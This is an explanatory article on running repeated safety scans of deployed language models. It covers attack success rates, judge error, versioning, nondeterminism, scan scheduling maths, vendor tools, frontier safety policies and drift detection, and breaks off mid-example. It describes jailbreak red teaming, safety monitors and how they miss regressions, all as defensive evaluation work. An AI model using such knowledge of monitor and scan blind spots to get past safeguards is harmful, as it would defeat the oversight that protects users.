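# Repeated Safety Scans of Deployed AI Models: Scheduling, Trend Tracking and Detecting Regressions After Updates

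## Repeated safety scans and the systems they test

A safety scan is an automated test of how easily someone could misuse an AI system. A program sends the system an attack suite, which is a varied set of adversarial prompts that ask for harmful or forbidden responses. A judge, which may be a simple rule, a classifier or another language model, then scores each response as safe or unsafe. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that produce a response scored as unsafe. Scanning is related to red teaming, in which people attack a system by hand to find its weaknesses. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* describes how a tool can store an attack that a person found against one model and try it on others.

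Many organisations that build products on a language model do not run the model themselves. These deployers send each request to a provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, through an application programming interface (API). The provider can change the model or the software around it while the deployer's own code stays the same, so a scan result may no longer hold a month later. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) concludes that red teaming has to be cyclical, especially when the application's structure changes. Repeated scans produce a series of attack success rates (ASRs), and a rise can be a sign that an update, even an unannounced one, has made the system easier to misuse.

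### One scan, step by step

When a bank scans its website's chat assistant, built on a provider's model, its safety team first chooses the target. The scan can call the bare model through the API or the finished assistant with the bank's instructions and filters in place. The results may differ a good deal, because a filter can block an answer that the model would otherwise give. The team also records the settings. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats settings such as the temperature and the maximum response length as parameters of the target itself, so strictly speaking, a scan under new settings measures a different system.

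The bank's attack suite has 200 prompts, fifty in each of four harm categories. Each prompt has to ask for something the assistant should refuse. But when Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of supposedly harmful prompts, they found that complying with only one of the ten under "political activities" would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A high ASR on prompts like those is weak evidence of danger. Some testing tools come with their own suites. NVIDIA's open-source garak tests for more than 120 categories of vulnerability, and Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent, which can also run on a schedule, includes seed prompts for each risk category.

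The judge then reads each prompt with its response and decides, sometimes wrongly, whether the attack succeeded. Microsoft warns that because its scans use generative models for this step, verdicts can vary and false positives are always possible. It advises people to review the results before acting on them.

Suppose the bank scans in March and again in April, with the same 200 prompts and one attempt at each.

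| Harm category | Prompts | Unsafe responses, March | Unsafe responses, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 50 | 4 (8%) | 2 (4%) |
| Self-harm | 50 | 1 (2%) | 6 (12%) |
| Hate | 50 | 3 (6%) | 3 (6%) |
| Personal data | 50 | 4 (8%) | 3 (6%) |
| All | 200 | 12 (6%) | 14 (7%) |

The overall ASR has hardly moved, while the figure for self-harm has risen sixfold, although five extra unsafe responses out of fifty could still be chance. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) argue for reporting results by category because a single global score can hide a serious failure when other categories improve. Their evidence is a small manual trial of 25 coding prompts on several Claude models, in which database and login functions held steady across versions while tasks with strict output formats drifted. The trial covered only coding, but averaging can hide failures in safety results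 in the same way.

Finally, the team stores the prompts, full responses, verdicts and settings, along with the model's identifier and the time, rather than only the percentages. Chouldechova and colleagues found that faulty comparisons often can't be repaired afterwards unless someone has logged the experiment in fine detail. They had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs were not enough. An assistant that uses tools needs fuller records. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, recommend keeping the text that the application assembled for the model, every tool call and its result, and every filter decision, since the final answer alone often doesn't show where two runs diverged.

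### What an attack success rate measures

An ASR looks like a plain percentage, but it depends on how many tries each prompt gets. In many studies the figure is really the share of attack *goals* that someone achieved, and a goal may count as achieved if any one of many attempts worked. With a success probability of p on a single try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

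so a prompt that works one time in a hundred will work at least once in 392 tries with a probability of about 98%. The number 392 comes from a real study that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise for setting such a figure beside the single-try ASR of a rival method. They also show how large the gap can get. For Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, earlier researchers had reported an ASR of 0.31 on 160 unmodified prompts with one response each; Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 responses per prompt at a high temperature, counted the best, and got 0.83. Their judge was not identical, though they expected it to agree largely with the original. A deployer who moves from one try to several between scans will see vulnerability "rise" in a model that has not changed at all.

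The judge's errors enter the figure as well. Write α for the true probability that an attack succeeds, TPR for the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches, and FPR for the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. On average the scan will then report

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If 5% of responses are actually unsafe, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 3% of safe responses, the reported ASR is about 7.4%. If an update then changes only how the model phrases its refusals, and the judge starts wrongly flagging 6% of safe responses, the reported ASR rises to about 10.2% even though the system is no less safe. A similar error has occurred between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two kinds of judge often marked a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 as harmful.

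### The layers of a deployed system

A scan of the bank's assistant tests everything between the customer's question and the answer on the screen, of which the model is only one part.

| Layer | What it does | Who controls it | Can the provider change it unseen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers that turn a text into probabilities for what comes next | Provider | Yes, unless it has promised to keep a version fixed |
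| System prompt | Standing instructions at the start of every conversation | Deployer, over an API; provider, in its own chat products | Yes, where the provider writes it |
| Input and output filters | Block or flag requests and responses | Either, often both | Yes, for its own filters |
| Serving software | Routes requests to machines, groups them and reuses earlier work | Provider | Yes |
| Sampling settings | Govern how much chance enters the choice of words | Deployer, where the provider allows it | Yes, for defaults and the sampling code |
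| Tools and documents | Databases, search and files that the assistant can consult | Deployer | No, though outside sources change by themselves |

Chishti and colleagues describe providers updating weights, safety policies and serving systems without changing the address that the deployer's software calls. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a given model identifier stay fixed, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, which occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. The classifiers matter most for a safety scan, because a new filter threshold can change the ASR even when the model stays the same.

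Some provider-side updates come with a notice. The 25 September entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records a fix for a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both released three days earlier. The model names stayed the same, and OpenAI recommended that customers who use image inputs rerun their evaluations.

A deployer can see that a model's answers have changed, but not why. Chishti and colleagues found that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, and they took this as a hint of an unannounced infrastructure change. They may be right, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, through a web interface that shows no fixed version, and ordinary randomness would explain the failure about as well. They acknowledge that new weights, modified safety policies, changes in serving and normal variation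 are hard to tell apart without more information from the provider.

### Pinned versions and aliases

A deployer's software calls a model by name. The name can be a pinned version, which is meant to keep serving one fixed model, or an alias, which the provider can point at a newer one. The spelling does not reliably show which kind it is. Up to the 4.5 generation, Anthropic's pinned names included a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the most recent dated snapshot. From the 4.6 generation on, pinned names have no date, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself the pinned version. Anthropic says it is a common misconception that these undated names switch to the latest model.

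How often an alias moves depends on the provider. Anthropic's *Models overview*, written when model names included dates, said that aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release. OpenAI's alias chat-latest follows the model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI moved it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. OpenAI advises developers to use its other models in production. A product name can also behave like an alias. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API but kept the name.

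Pinning removes the largest source of unannounced change, so deployers who want stable safety behaviour have good reason to pin. However, the filters and serving software around the weights can still change, and the pinned model will eventually be retired. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets the minimum notice before retirement at six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require a shorter period. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it will shut down gpt-5.1-2025-11-13, a dated snapshot, on 1 April 2027, less than seventeen months after the date in its name. A series of scans that runs for years will therefore have to switch from one model to another.

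### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Even with nothing changed, two scans rarely match response for response. The main reason is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a raw score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. A setting called temperature, T, controls how even the draw is:

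probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / sum over all tokens j of exp(z_j / T)

Hydari and Iqbal give an example of four tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top token has a probability of 0.869 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.637 at 1.0 and 0.453 at 2.0. If the top token opens a refusal and one of the others opens a compliant answer, then at 0.5 or 1.0 the same prompt would produce a refusal on most runs and something else on the rest, because the first token influences the ones after it.

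Commercial APIs can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the top token, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it attributes this to varying server load. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round at each step, (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c). The difference usually goes unnoticed, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then follows from the new token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) adds that successive requests are likely to reach different processors.

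Reusing computation from earlier requests can also change a model's answers, even without batching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested two widely used serving programs by sending requests one at a time at temperature zero. Repeated runs matched in every token and every probability when this reuse was switched off. When it was on, as it is by default in most such software, a request could get a different answer depending on what the server still held in memory from earlier requests. A deployer who calls a provider's API cannot see that memory and usually cannot reset it.

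*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time, even at temperature zero. Most of this variation is harmless for a safety scan, since two refusals in different words both count as refusals. The ASR changes only when a response flips between refusing and complying. Deployers cannot always reduce the variation by setting the temperature to zero. For example, OpenAI does not let customers set the temperature of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship at launch in September 2026.

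### Regressions, false alarms, power and delay

A regression is a real worsening in a system's safety behaviour compared with an earlier version. The baseline is the earlier scan or scans used for comparison. In the bank's case, the March scan is the baseline, and April's jump in the self-harm category could be a regression or run-to-run noise, which is the variation between repeated scans of an unchanged system.

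Any rule for deciding whether a system has regressed can go wrong in two ways: it can raise a false alarm when the system hasn't changed, or it can miss a real regression. Power is the probability of catching a regression of a given size. Suppose the bank investigates whenever four or more of the fifty self-harm prompts succeed, and suppose that attempts are independent and equally likely to work. If the true rate is still 2%, about two scans in a hundred will raise a false alarm. If the true rate has risen to 12%, about 87 in a hundred will catch it. Raising the threshold to five successes cuts false alarms to roughly three in a thousand, but power falls to about 73%. With only fifty prompts, the bank can't have both the lower false alarm rate and the higher power, but with more prompts it could.

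Detection delay is the time from the start of a regression to the scan that reveals it. If the provider changes a filter the day after the bank's monthly scan, the bank will wait about a month to find out, or about two months if the next scan misses it.

### Scans, pre-release evaluations and traffic monitoring

Before a launch, a provider or deployer can test a system thoroughly, using people who can improvise. NVIDIA has human red teams check its models before release and postpones the release if a model falls short. These testers look for failures that stored prompts would miss, and one successful attempt is enough to show that a failure is possible. A stored set of prompts can reveal weaknesses, but a perfect score on it does not prove that a model is secure, because the developer may have patched the model against those very prompts. A pre-release evaluation covers only the version tested,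 so it cannot detect later changes, such as a provider loosening a filter.

Traffic monitoring tracks what real users do. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that follow a response or conversation in progress and raise an alarm when a safety score drops below a threshold, early enough to stop the output. The paper measures false alarms, power and detection delay over individual outputs and conversations, whereas a scanning team measures them over scans. Its false alarm rate is the share of safe outputs or conversations that the monitor flags, and its delay is the fraction of the sequence that has passed when the monitor raises a correct alarm. The quality of the score limits how well a monitor can perform. Power came close to 1 with a classifier trained for the task, but stayed below 0.8 with Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier,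 on multi-turn red-team conversations.

Monitoring can detect kinds of misuse that no attack suite contains, and it shows how much harm is reaching people. A scan does neither. Microsoft notes that its automated runs use synthetic data and represent only an adversarial population, with no sample of ordinary use. A scan's advantage is its fixed set of questions. If a new trick for getting round refusals spreads on social media, the bank's monitor may flag three times as many conversations in a week, and that count alone wouldn't show whether the model or the customers had changed. An update might also weaken the assistant's refusals on self-harm when no customer is asking about it. The monitor would not detect the change, but a scan that night could, before any customer encountered it.

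## Scheduled and on-demand scans compared

A scheduled scan runs at a set time, whether or not anyone suspects a change. If the bank runs its attack suite every Sunday night, it can discover a new filter threshold that the provider never mentioned. But many scheduled scans find nothing. A deployer who scanned OpenAI's chat-latest every night from 24 June to 24 November 2026, when the alias moved four times, would have run about 150 scans. Nearly all of them would have tested the same model as the night before, and each would have carried a small risk of a false alarm.

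A person or an event starts an on-demand scan. The bank's team might run one after rewriting the assistant's system prompt or reading about a bug fix in the provider's changelog. These scans are rare, so each can be large. The team can also run one within hours of a change, but only if someone knows about the change. If the provider loosens a filter without announcing it, a team that scans only on demand has no reason to scan until a customer or a journalist finds the problem.

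An on-demand scan also needs a baseline, and a team without a schedule may not have a recent one. Suppose the bank scanned after an update in January and next scans after an update in July. If the ASR has risen, the cause may be the July update or any unannounced change in between. If the provider keeps the old and new pinned versions online together, the team can avoid this problem by scanning both on the same day. It can't do this with a filter, because the provider normally offers no access to the old filter.

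Scanning immediately after an update can also mislead. If a provider rolls out the update over several days, a scan on the first day may reach the old version and wrongly suggest that the new one is safe. A second scan a few days later is a simple precaution.

### The average wait for a lasting regression

Take a regression that starts at a random moment and lasts until someone finds it. Scans run every T days, and each has the same power p, independently of the others. The next scan comes T/2 days after the start on average. If it misses the regression, the team waits another T days for the next chance. On average it takes 1/p scans to get a detection, of which 1/p − 1 are misses, so the expected detection delay is

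D = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

A weekly scan that never misses a regression detects it after 3.5 days on average. If each scan has only a 50% chance of catching the regression, the average delay is 10.5 days, and one regression in eight is still undetected after three scans. In the bank's self-harm example, the stricter alarm rule reduced the power from about 87% to 73%, which lengthens the average delay from about 20 days to 26 when scans run every 30 days.

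When the attack suite is frozen, the formula's most doubtful assumption is that repeated scans are independent. If the update has weakened the assistant against a kind of attack that no prompt in the suite uses, p is zero and the bank can repeat the scan for years without finding the weakness. If only two or three prompts test for the weakness, a scan that misses it once is likely to miss it again.

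The regression may not start at a random point in the schedule either. If a provider usually ships changes on Tuesdays and the bank scans on Mondays, even a perfect weekly scan takes about six days to detect a regression. Varying the scan day removes that bias. The formula also treats the regression as reaching its full size at once, and it leaves out the time needed to run the scan and have a person check the flagged responses. A team that reviews results only on Friday afternoons could easily add more delay than it saved by scanning daily.

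### Faults that disappear again

Some faults end before anyone outside the provider has measured them. OpenAI, for example, withdrew a GPT-4o update within days in April 2025. For a fault that lasts d days, with d shorter than T, the chance that any scan falls inside it is

d / T

To see why, suppose a fault lasts d days and starts at a random time, and scans run every T days. If d is no greater than T, the chance that a scan runs during the fault is d/T. For a three-day fault, this is 3/7, or 43%, with weekly scans and 3% with quarterly scans, which run every 91 days. These figures are upper limits on the chance of detection, since a scan that runs during the fault can still miss it. If such a scan detects the fault with probability p, the overall chance of detection is p × d/T. When the fault lasts longer than T, at least one scan is certain to run during it.

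An on-demand scan is of little use once a fault has disappeared. By the time complaints reach the safety team, the provider may have restored the old behaviour, in which case the scan will look normal. The team would then have only its stored customer conversations as evidence.

A fault can also come and go within a day. Server load can change a model's answers (see the previous section), so a scan that always runs at two in the morning could miss a behaviour that appears only under heavy load. The bank could run the scan at a different hour each night without using more prompts, though it would have to expect a little more noise between runs.

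### Dividing a fixed budget

Scanning as often as possible is not always the best use of a fixed budget, because more frequent scans have to be smaller and so have less statistical power.

Suppose the bank can run 2,800 prompts every 28 days. The true ASR has been 10%, which the bank knows precisely from a long series of scans, and an update raises it to 15%. Whichever schedule it chooses, the bank wants an average of no more than 0.05 false alarms per 28 days, or one in about a year and a half. Each daily scan can then have a false alarm probability of at most 0.05/28, or about 0.0018, while a single monthly scan can have one of 0.05.

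For a scan of n prompts, the normal approximation puts the alarm threshold at

threshold = 0.10 + z × √(0.10 × 0.90 / n)

where z is the number of standard deviations that leaves the allowed false alarm probability in the upper tail. For daily scans of 100 prompts, z is 2.91 and the threshold is 18.7%. After the update the measured ASR averages 15%, with a standard deviation of √(0.15 × 0.85 / 100), or 3.6 percentage points. It passes 18.7% on only about 15% of days. Putting p = 0.147 and T = 1 into the delay formula gives 6.3 days. The table repeats the calculation for other schedules, and for a smaller and a larger regression.

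| Schedule | Prompts per scan | Alarm above | Power if ASR rises to 15% | Delay if it rises to 12% | Delay if it rises to 15% | Delay if it rises to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 100 | 18.7% | 15% | 52 days | 6.3 days | 0.5 days |
| Twice a week | 350 | 14.0% | 70% | 26 days | 3.3 days | 1.8 days |
| Weekly | 700 | 12.5% | 97% | 18 days | 3.7 days | 3.5 days |
| Every two weeks | 1,400 | 11.6% | over 99% | 13 days | 7.0 days | 7.0 days |
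| Every 28 days | 2,800 | 10.9% | over 99% | 15 days | 14 days | 14 days |

For the rise to 15%, daily scanning takes longer than weekly scanning. Monthly scanning is slowest because the scans are so infrequent, though each one almost always detects the rise. The order changes with the size of the regression. Daily scans detect a jump to 30% within about half a day on average, but they take more than seven weeks to detect a rise to 12%, which even monthly scans detect sooner. A team therefore has to decide what size of regression it cares about before choosing an interval. Fewer, larger scans could be better for a category such as self-harm, where a small rise may matter a great deal.

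The normal approximation makes the daily schedule look better than it is, because with 100 prompts an unusually high count is more likely than the approximation predicts. Under an exact binomial calculation, the alarm must be set at 21 unsafe responses to stay within the limit on false alarms. A daily scan then catches the rise to 15% only about 6.6% of the time, and the expected delay is about 14.6 days, slightly longer than for the monthly scan. The weekly delay barely changes. All these delays apply to a bank that judges each scan alone. Pooling several days' results would recover much of the statistical power that the small scans lose.

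Short-lived faults also favour an intermediate scan frequency. If the ASR rises to 15% for three days and then falls back to its usual level, the normal approximation gives twice-weekly scans about a 60% chance of detecting the rise, compared with 41% for weekly scans, 38% for daily scans and 11% for monthly scans. The exact calculation lowers the daily figure to about 19%.

The results depend heavily on the limit on false alarms. If the bank applied the usual 5% limit to every daily scan, it would find the rise to 15% in about a day and a half. It would also get an average of 1.4 false alarms every 28 days, or about one every three weeks, and the people who investigate them may start to ignore alarms.

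### Combining the schedule with scans on demand

The bank can get most of that speed without the false alarms by scanning again whenever a daily result looks suspicious. Suppose it runs a scheduled scan of 75 prompts a day and keeps the remaining 700 in reserve. Whenever 13 or more of the 75 succeed, it runs all 700 at once and raises an alarm only if the larger scan also shows a rise, this time with a 5% false alarm limit.

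On an unchanged system with an ASR of 10%, the small scan reaches 13 successes about once in 28 days. Over that period, the scheme therefore uses about 2,800 prompts and raises slightly under 0.05 false alarms. If the ASR rises to 15%, the small scan reaches 13 successes on about a third of days, and the large scan then confirms the rise 99% of the time. The expected delay is about two and a half days, compared with 3.7 days for weekly scans that use the same number of prompts. The chance of catching a three-day fault increases to about 70% if the large scan follows on the same day.

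A change-triggered scan starts when there is a sign that the system has changed. The deployer's release software can start one whenever somebody edits the system prompt or connects a new tool. For provider-side updates, the trigger could be a new changelog entry, a different model identifier in the response, or an alert from an automatic detector that compares the model's outputs over time.

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes a specific set of triggers for products in fields such as healthcare and finance. The example is an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform. Its developers keep a frozen suite of important cases, which includes failures they have seen before, and the suite runs automatically after any of these changes:

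- a new provider or model version
- new prompt templates, or a new method of ranking the documents that the assistant retrieves
- a major update to the documents themselves

The team compares the scan results with the baseline, ignoring differences in wording and checking for broken rules, such as weaker refusals or a greater tendency to leak sensitive data. It then accepts the update or rolls it back.

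The list of triggers covers the deployer's own changes well but the provider's less well, because a provider may change a filter or a request router without changing the model version. Zhou's framework partly covers this gap by also rerunning selected tests on the live system from time to time, with an alert when a previously passing test fails. It sets no interval for these reruns. The triggers come from a review of earlier literature and experience with one clinical research product, so they are more a sensible starting point than a tested list.

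A trigger that reacts to every small change costs some unnecessary scans. One that misses a change is more serious when no schedule stands behind it, since nothing then limits how long the regression can last. Let q be the share of regressions that come with a usable sign of change, and suppose that the team scans L days after each of those and finds the problem. The average wait over all regressions is then roughly

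qL + (1 − q) × T(1/p − 1/2)

If half of all regressions come with such a sign and the bank responds in a day, adding triggered scans to the weekly schedule cuts the average from 3.7 days to about 2.4. However, deployers don't know q. They can count the updates that a provider announces, but they may never hear of the others. A deployer on a pinned model can reasonably guess that q is high, because most of the remaining changes will be its own.

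### What the makers of scanning tools recommend

Published advice on scan intervals varies by a factor of about ninety. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* suggests, as a starting point, scanning high-risk agents (AI systems that can act through tools) every quarter and lower-risk ones every six months. It also suggests extra scans after significant changes, such as a model upgrade or a new tool connection. The interval should depend on the agent's risk and how often it changes.

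By the delay formula, a quarterly scan that never misses takes about 45 days on average to find a lasting regression, and a half-yearly scan takes three months. Those waits are long for an assistant that talks to the public. They are easier to defend for an agent on a pinned model whose prompts, tools and documents all belong to the deployer, since the extra scans would cover most changes. For an agent on an alias, or behind filters that the provider controls, Microsoft's suggestion leaves unannounced changes to the quarterly or half-yearly scans.

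Microsoft recommends that each scan include both the original attacks and any developed since. This is good advice, but only the original attacks allow a direct comparison before and after a model update, since both versions have faced them. Failing a new attack after the update doesn't establish a security regression, because the old version might have failed it too. Microsoft calls such a failure a regression if the agent passed everything at deployment, but the team can confirm that only by running the new attacks on the old version, if it is still available.

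Foundry is Microsoft's platform for building and running AI applications. In a public preview announced in November 2025, teams could schedule red-teaming runs in Foundry or start them from the automated pipeline that tests and releases their code (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud* states that cloud runs support only models deployed through Foundry or Azure OpenAI and agents in the customer's own Foundry project, so a bank that hosts its assistant elsewhere would need another tool. For agents, a run can generate attacks from a team-approved list of prohibited actions. Two scheduled runs may then use different prompts, which may account for part of any change in the ASR.

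*Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming*, a guide from the open-source AI evaluation and red-teaming tool Promptfoo, describes much more frequent scans. Its sample workflow runs at 2 a.m. every day and can also be started by hand. The guide advises running the existing tests daily and generating new ones weekly or monthly, because new prompts add variation that can hide a real change or be mistaken for one. This division works well because the daily runs show whether the system has changed, while the new prompts add attacks that the old suite lacks.

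The sample workflow uses the command that generates and then evaluates tests, although the guide recommends the command that only evaluates them for comparable results. It also installs the latest version of Promptfoo for every run, so an update to the tool could affect the results. A team that copies the workflow should check that the prompts stay the same from night to night and should fix the tool's version. The alarm is triggered by an ASR above 15%, regardless of how many prompts the scan contains.

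OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying Promptfoo, subject to the usual closing conditions, and that work on the open-source project would continue. A deployer who scans an OpenAI model with Promptfoo may therefore be using a tool owned by the model's maker. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the deployer can inspect the code, keep its own prompts and responses, and have another judge score them. This cross-check would be worth doing for results that the deployer will show to a regulator or a customer.

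The purchase also affects teams that used OpenAI's own testing product, Evals. In June 2026, OpenAI said it was winding Evals down and recommended Promptfoo as a replacement (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) gives 30 November as the scheduled closing date for the hosted service. According to OpenAI's migration guide, customers need to recreate each test by hand and validate any recreated judge, especially one that uses a language model, before relying on it to decide whether a system has regressed. A team in the middle of a long series of scans would benefit from running both tools side by side for a few scans before Evals closes. Otherwise, the team may be unable to tell whether a jump in results at the changeover came from the judge or the model.

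### How often developers re-test their own models

The companies that train the most capable models also publish rules about repeated testing, but most of those rules cover dangerous-capability evaluations rather than safety scans. These evaluations measure how much a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Testers try to draw out the model's best performance, sometimes with its safeguards off. A safety scan measures how easily an attacker gets past the safeguards when they are on. A looser filter can double the ASR without making the model more capable, so a provider can follow its capability testing schedule and still miss the change that worries the bank.

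Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, each report covers all of the company's publicly deployed models. The report documents the models' capability and alignment evaluations, the safeguards in place and how well those safeguards work. The interval applies to publishing the report, a lighter requirement than rerunning every evaluation on unchanged models.

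The policy also has event triggers. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by a misaligned system. Both triggers respond to new dangers from a stronger model, so an update that weakened a model's refusals without changing its abilities would set off neither.

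In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after the end of the three-month interval that its policy then required. It said the extra days had allowed better elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full capabilities, and it extended the interval to six months so that teams would not rush. Avoiding rushed work is a fair reason to run capability evaluations less often, since they take skilled people weeks to prepare, but it applies much less to a stored attack suite that a program can run overnight.

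For jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model past its safeguards, the policy promises continual assessment through red teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence, but it names no interval. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty programme together. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, after building an automated red-teaming system and comparing it with bounties that ran from April to September. This work is much closer to repeated scanning than the Risk Reports are. But the goal covered only the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons, and the comparison used only the biological ones, so the bank learns nothing from it about fraud or self-harm.

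OpenAI ties its testing to events. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes the 2025 revision of the company's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. OpenAI increasingly updates models without fully retraining them, so it planned automated tests that could keep up with frequent changes, alongside in-depth reviews. It can also reopen an assessment when new data appears. Deployers face the same problem of frequent updates, although the framework again covers severe harm from advanced capabilities.

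OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting that framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes evaluations of both models and safeguards at three stages: research, use by employees and public release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. These reviews are large triggered scans, and like other triggered scans, they can miss changes that don't set off the trigger. For example, a small change to a model that is already public may not involve a new stage.

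Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other high-risk industries, and concluded that vague commitments often make it difficult to tell whether a company has kept its word. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The scores predate the current version of Anthropic's policy, and they measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues also give a reason to retest an unchanged model: attackers develop new methods, so a safeguard that worked at release may stop working.

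These documents now carry more legal weight. The EU AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that providers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set risk management criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. A promise to test every three months could therefore become enforceable, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic's voluntary policy may not be covered, since the company says it addresses SB 53's requirements in separate documents.

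## Detecting that a provider has changed a model

Providers do not announce every update, so a deployer that relies on change-triggered scans needs a way to detect the unannounced ones. It can send the model a few harmless prompts at regular intervals and compare the new answers with earlier ones. This costs far less than a safety scan because it only tests whether the service still produces the same distribution of outputs. If the outputs have shifted, the deployer runs the full attack suite to find out whether the model has become easier to misuse.

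### The question as a two-sample test

Let P be the distribution of responses that a service gave to a fixed set of prompts last month, and Q the distribution it gives to the same prompts today. The hypothesis to test is

P = Q

The deployer can observe only a sample of responses from each distribution, and two samples will differ a little even if nothing has changed. A two-sample test reduces the difference to one number and estimates how often chance alone would produce a number at least that large. This frequency is the p-value.

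A permutation test is a simple way to get the p-value. The software pools the old and new responses, repeatedly splits them into two groups at random, and computes the difference between the groups each time. If P and Q are the same, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, so the real split should look much like the random ones. If only one random split in a hundred gives a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01.

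A small p-value is evidence that the outputs have changed, but not that they have become worse. An update that makes the model refuse more harmful requests or makes it wordier also changes the distribution of outputs.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare samples of complete answers using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. For each prompt,

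MMD = average k within the old sample + average k within the new sample − 2 × average k between the samples

where k is the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. Say that two old answers match at 30 of 50 positions on average, two new answers also match at 30, and an old and a new answer match at only 24. The MMD is then 30 + 30 − 48 = 12. If the model hasn't changed, an old and a new answer should match about as often as two old ones do, which puts the MMD close to zero.

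In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had watermarked or quantised. Quantising a model means storing its weights at lower precision, which makes it cheaper to run. The test was much weaker when the precision fell only from 32 bits to 16. It also detected fine-tuning (further training on new examples) after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when those examples were computer code and the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. This is encouraging for safety monitoring because it suggests that harmless prompts can reveal a change made for an unrelated purpose.

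Other tests first reduce each answer to a few measurements. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) measures features such as word count, emotional tone and how predictable the text is to an older language model. It compares the old and new distributions of each feature with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With samples of 22,000 texts from two OpenAI models, both since superseded, the test detected shifts of four or five percentage points in the share of texts that came from the second model, but missed shifts of one point. The features are easy to interpret, but generating thousands of full texts for every check would cost more than many safety scans.

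*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that uses 800 very short answers to a fixed set of prompts. It turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compares the lists statistically. It repeats this every few hours and adds up the evidence since the last baseline, so several comparisons together can reveal a change too small to show in one.

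### Tracking log probabilities

A written answer shows only which token the software drew. A deployer who counts answers would need roughly 1,600 from each version to detect a change in a token's probability from 50% to 55% with 80% power. Some services also return log probabilities (logprobs), which show the same change directly, as a rise from −0.69 to −0.60.

Logprobs fluctuate between identical requests, so checking whether they match exactly would raise constant false alarms. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* gets round this by averaging. The deployer sends the one-letter prompt "x", asks for a single token of output with the logprobs of the likeliest candidates, and repeats this N times. Where a candidate is missing from one response's list, the software fills in the lowest logprob on that list. It then averages each token's logprob over the N requests and calculates

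S = (1/n) × sum over all n tokens of |old average − new average|

A permutation test on the 2N responses gives the p-value. In this invented example, N is four and the service returns only two tokens.

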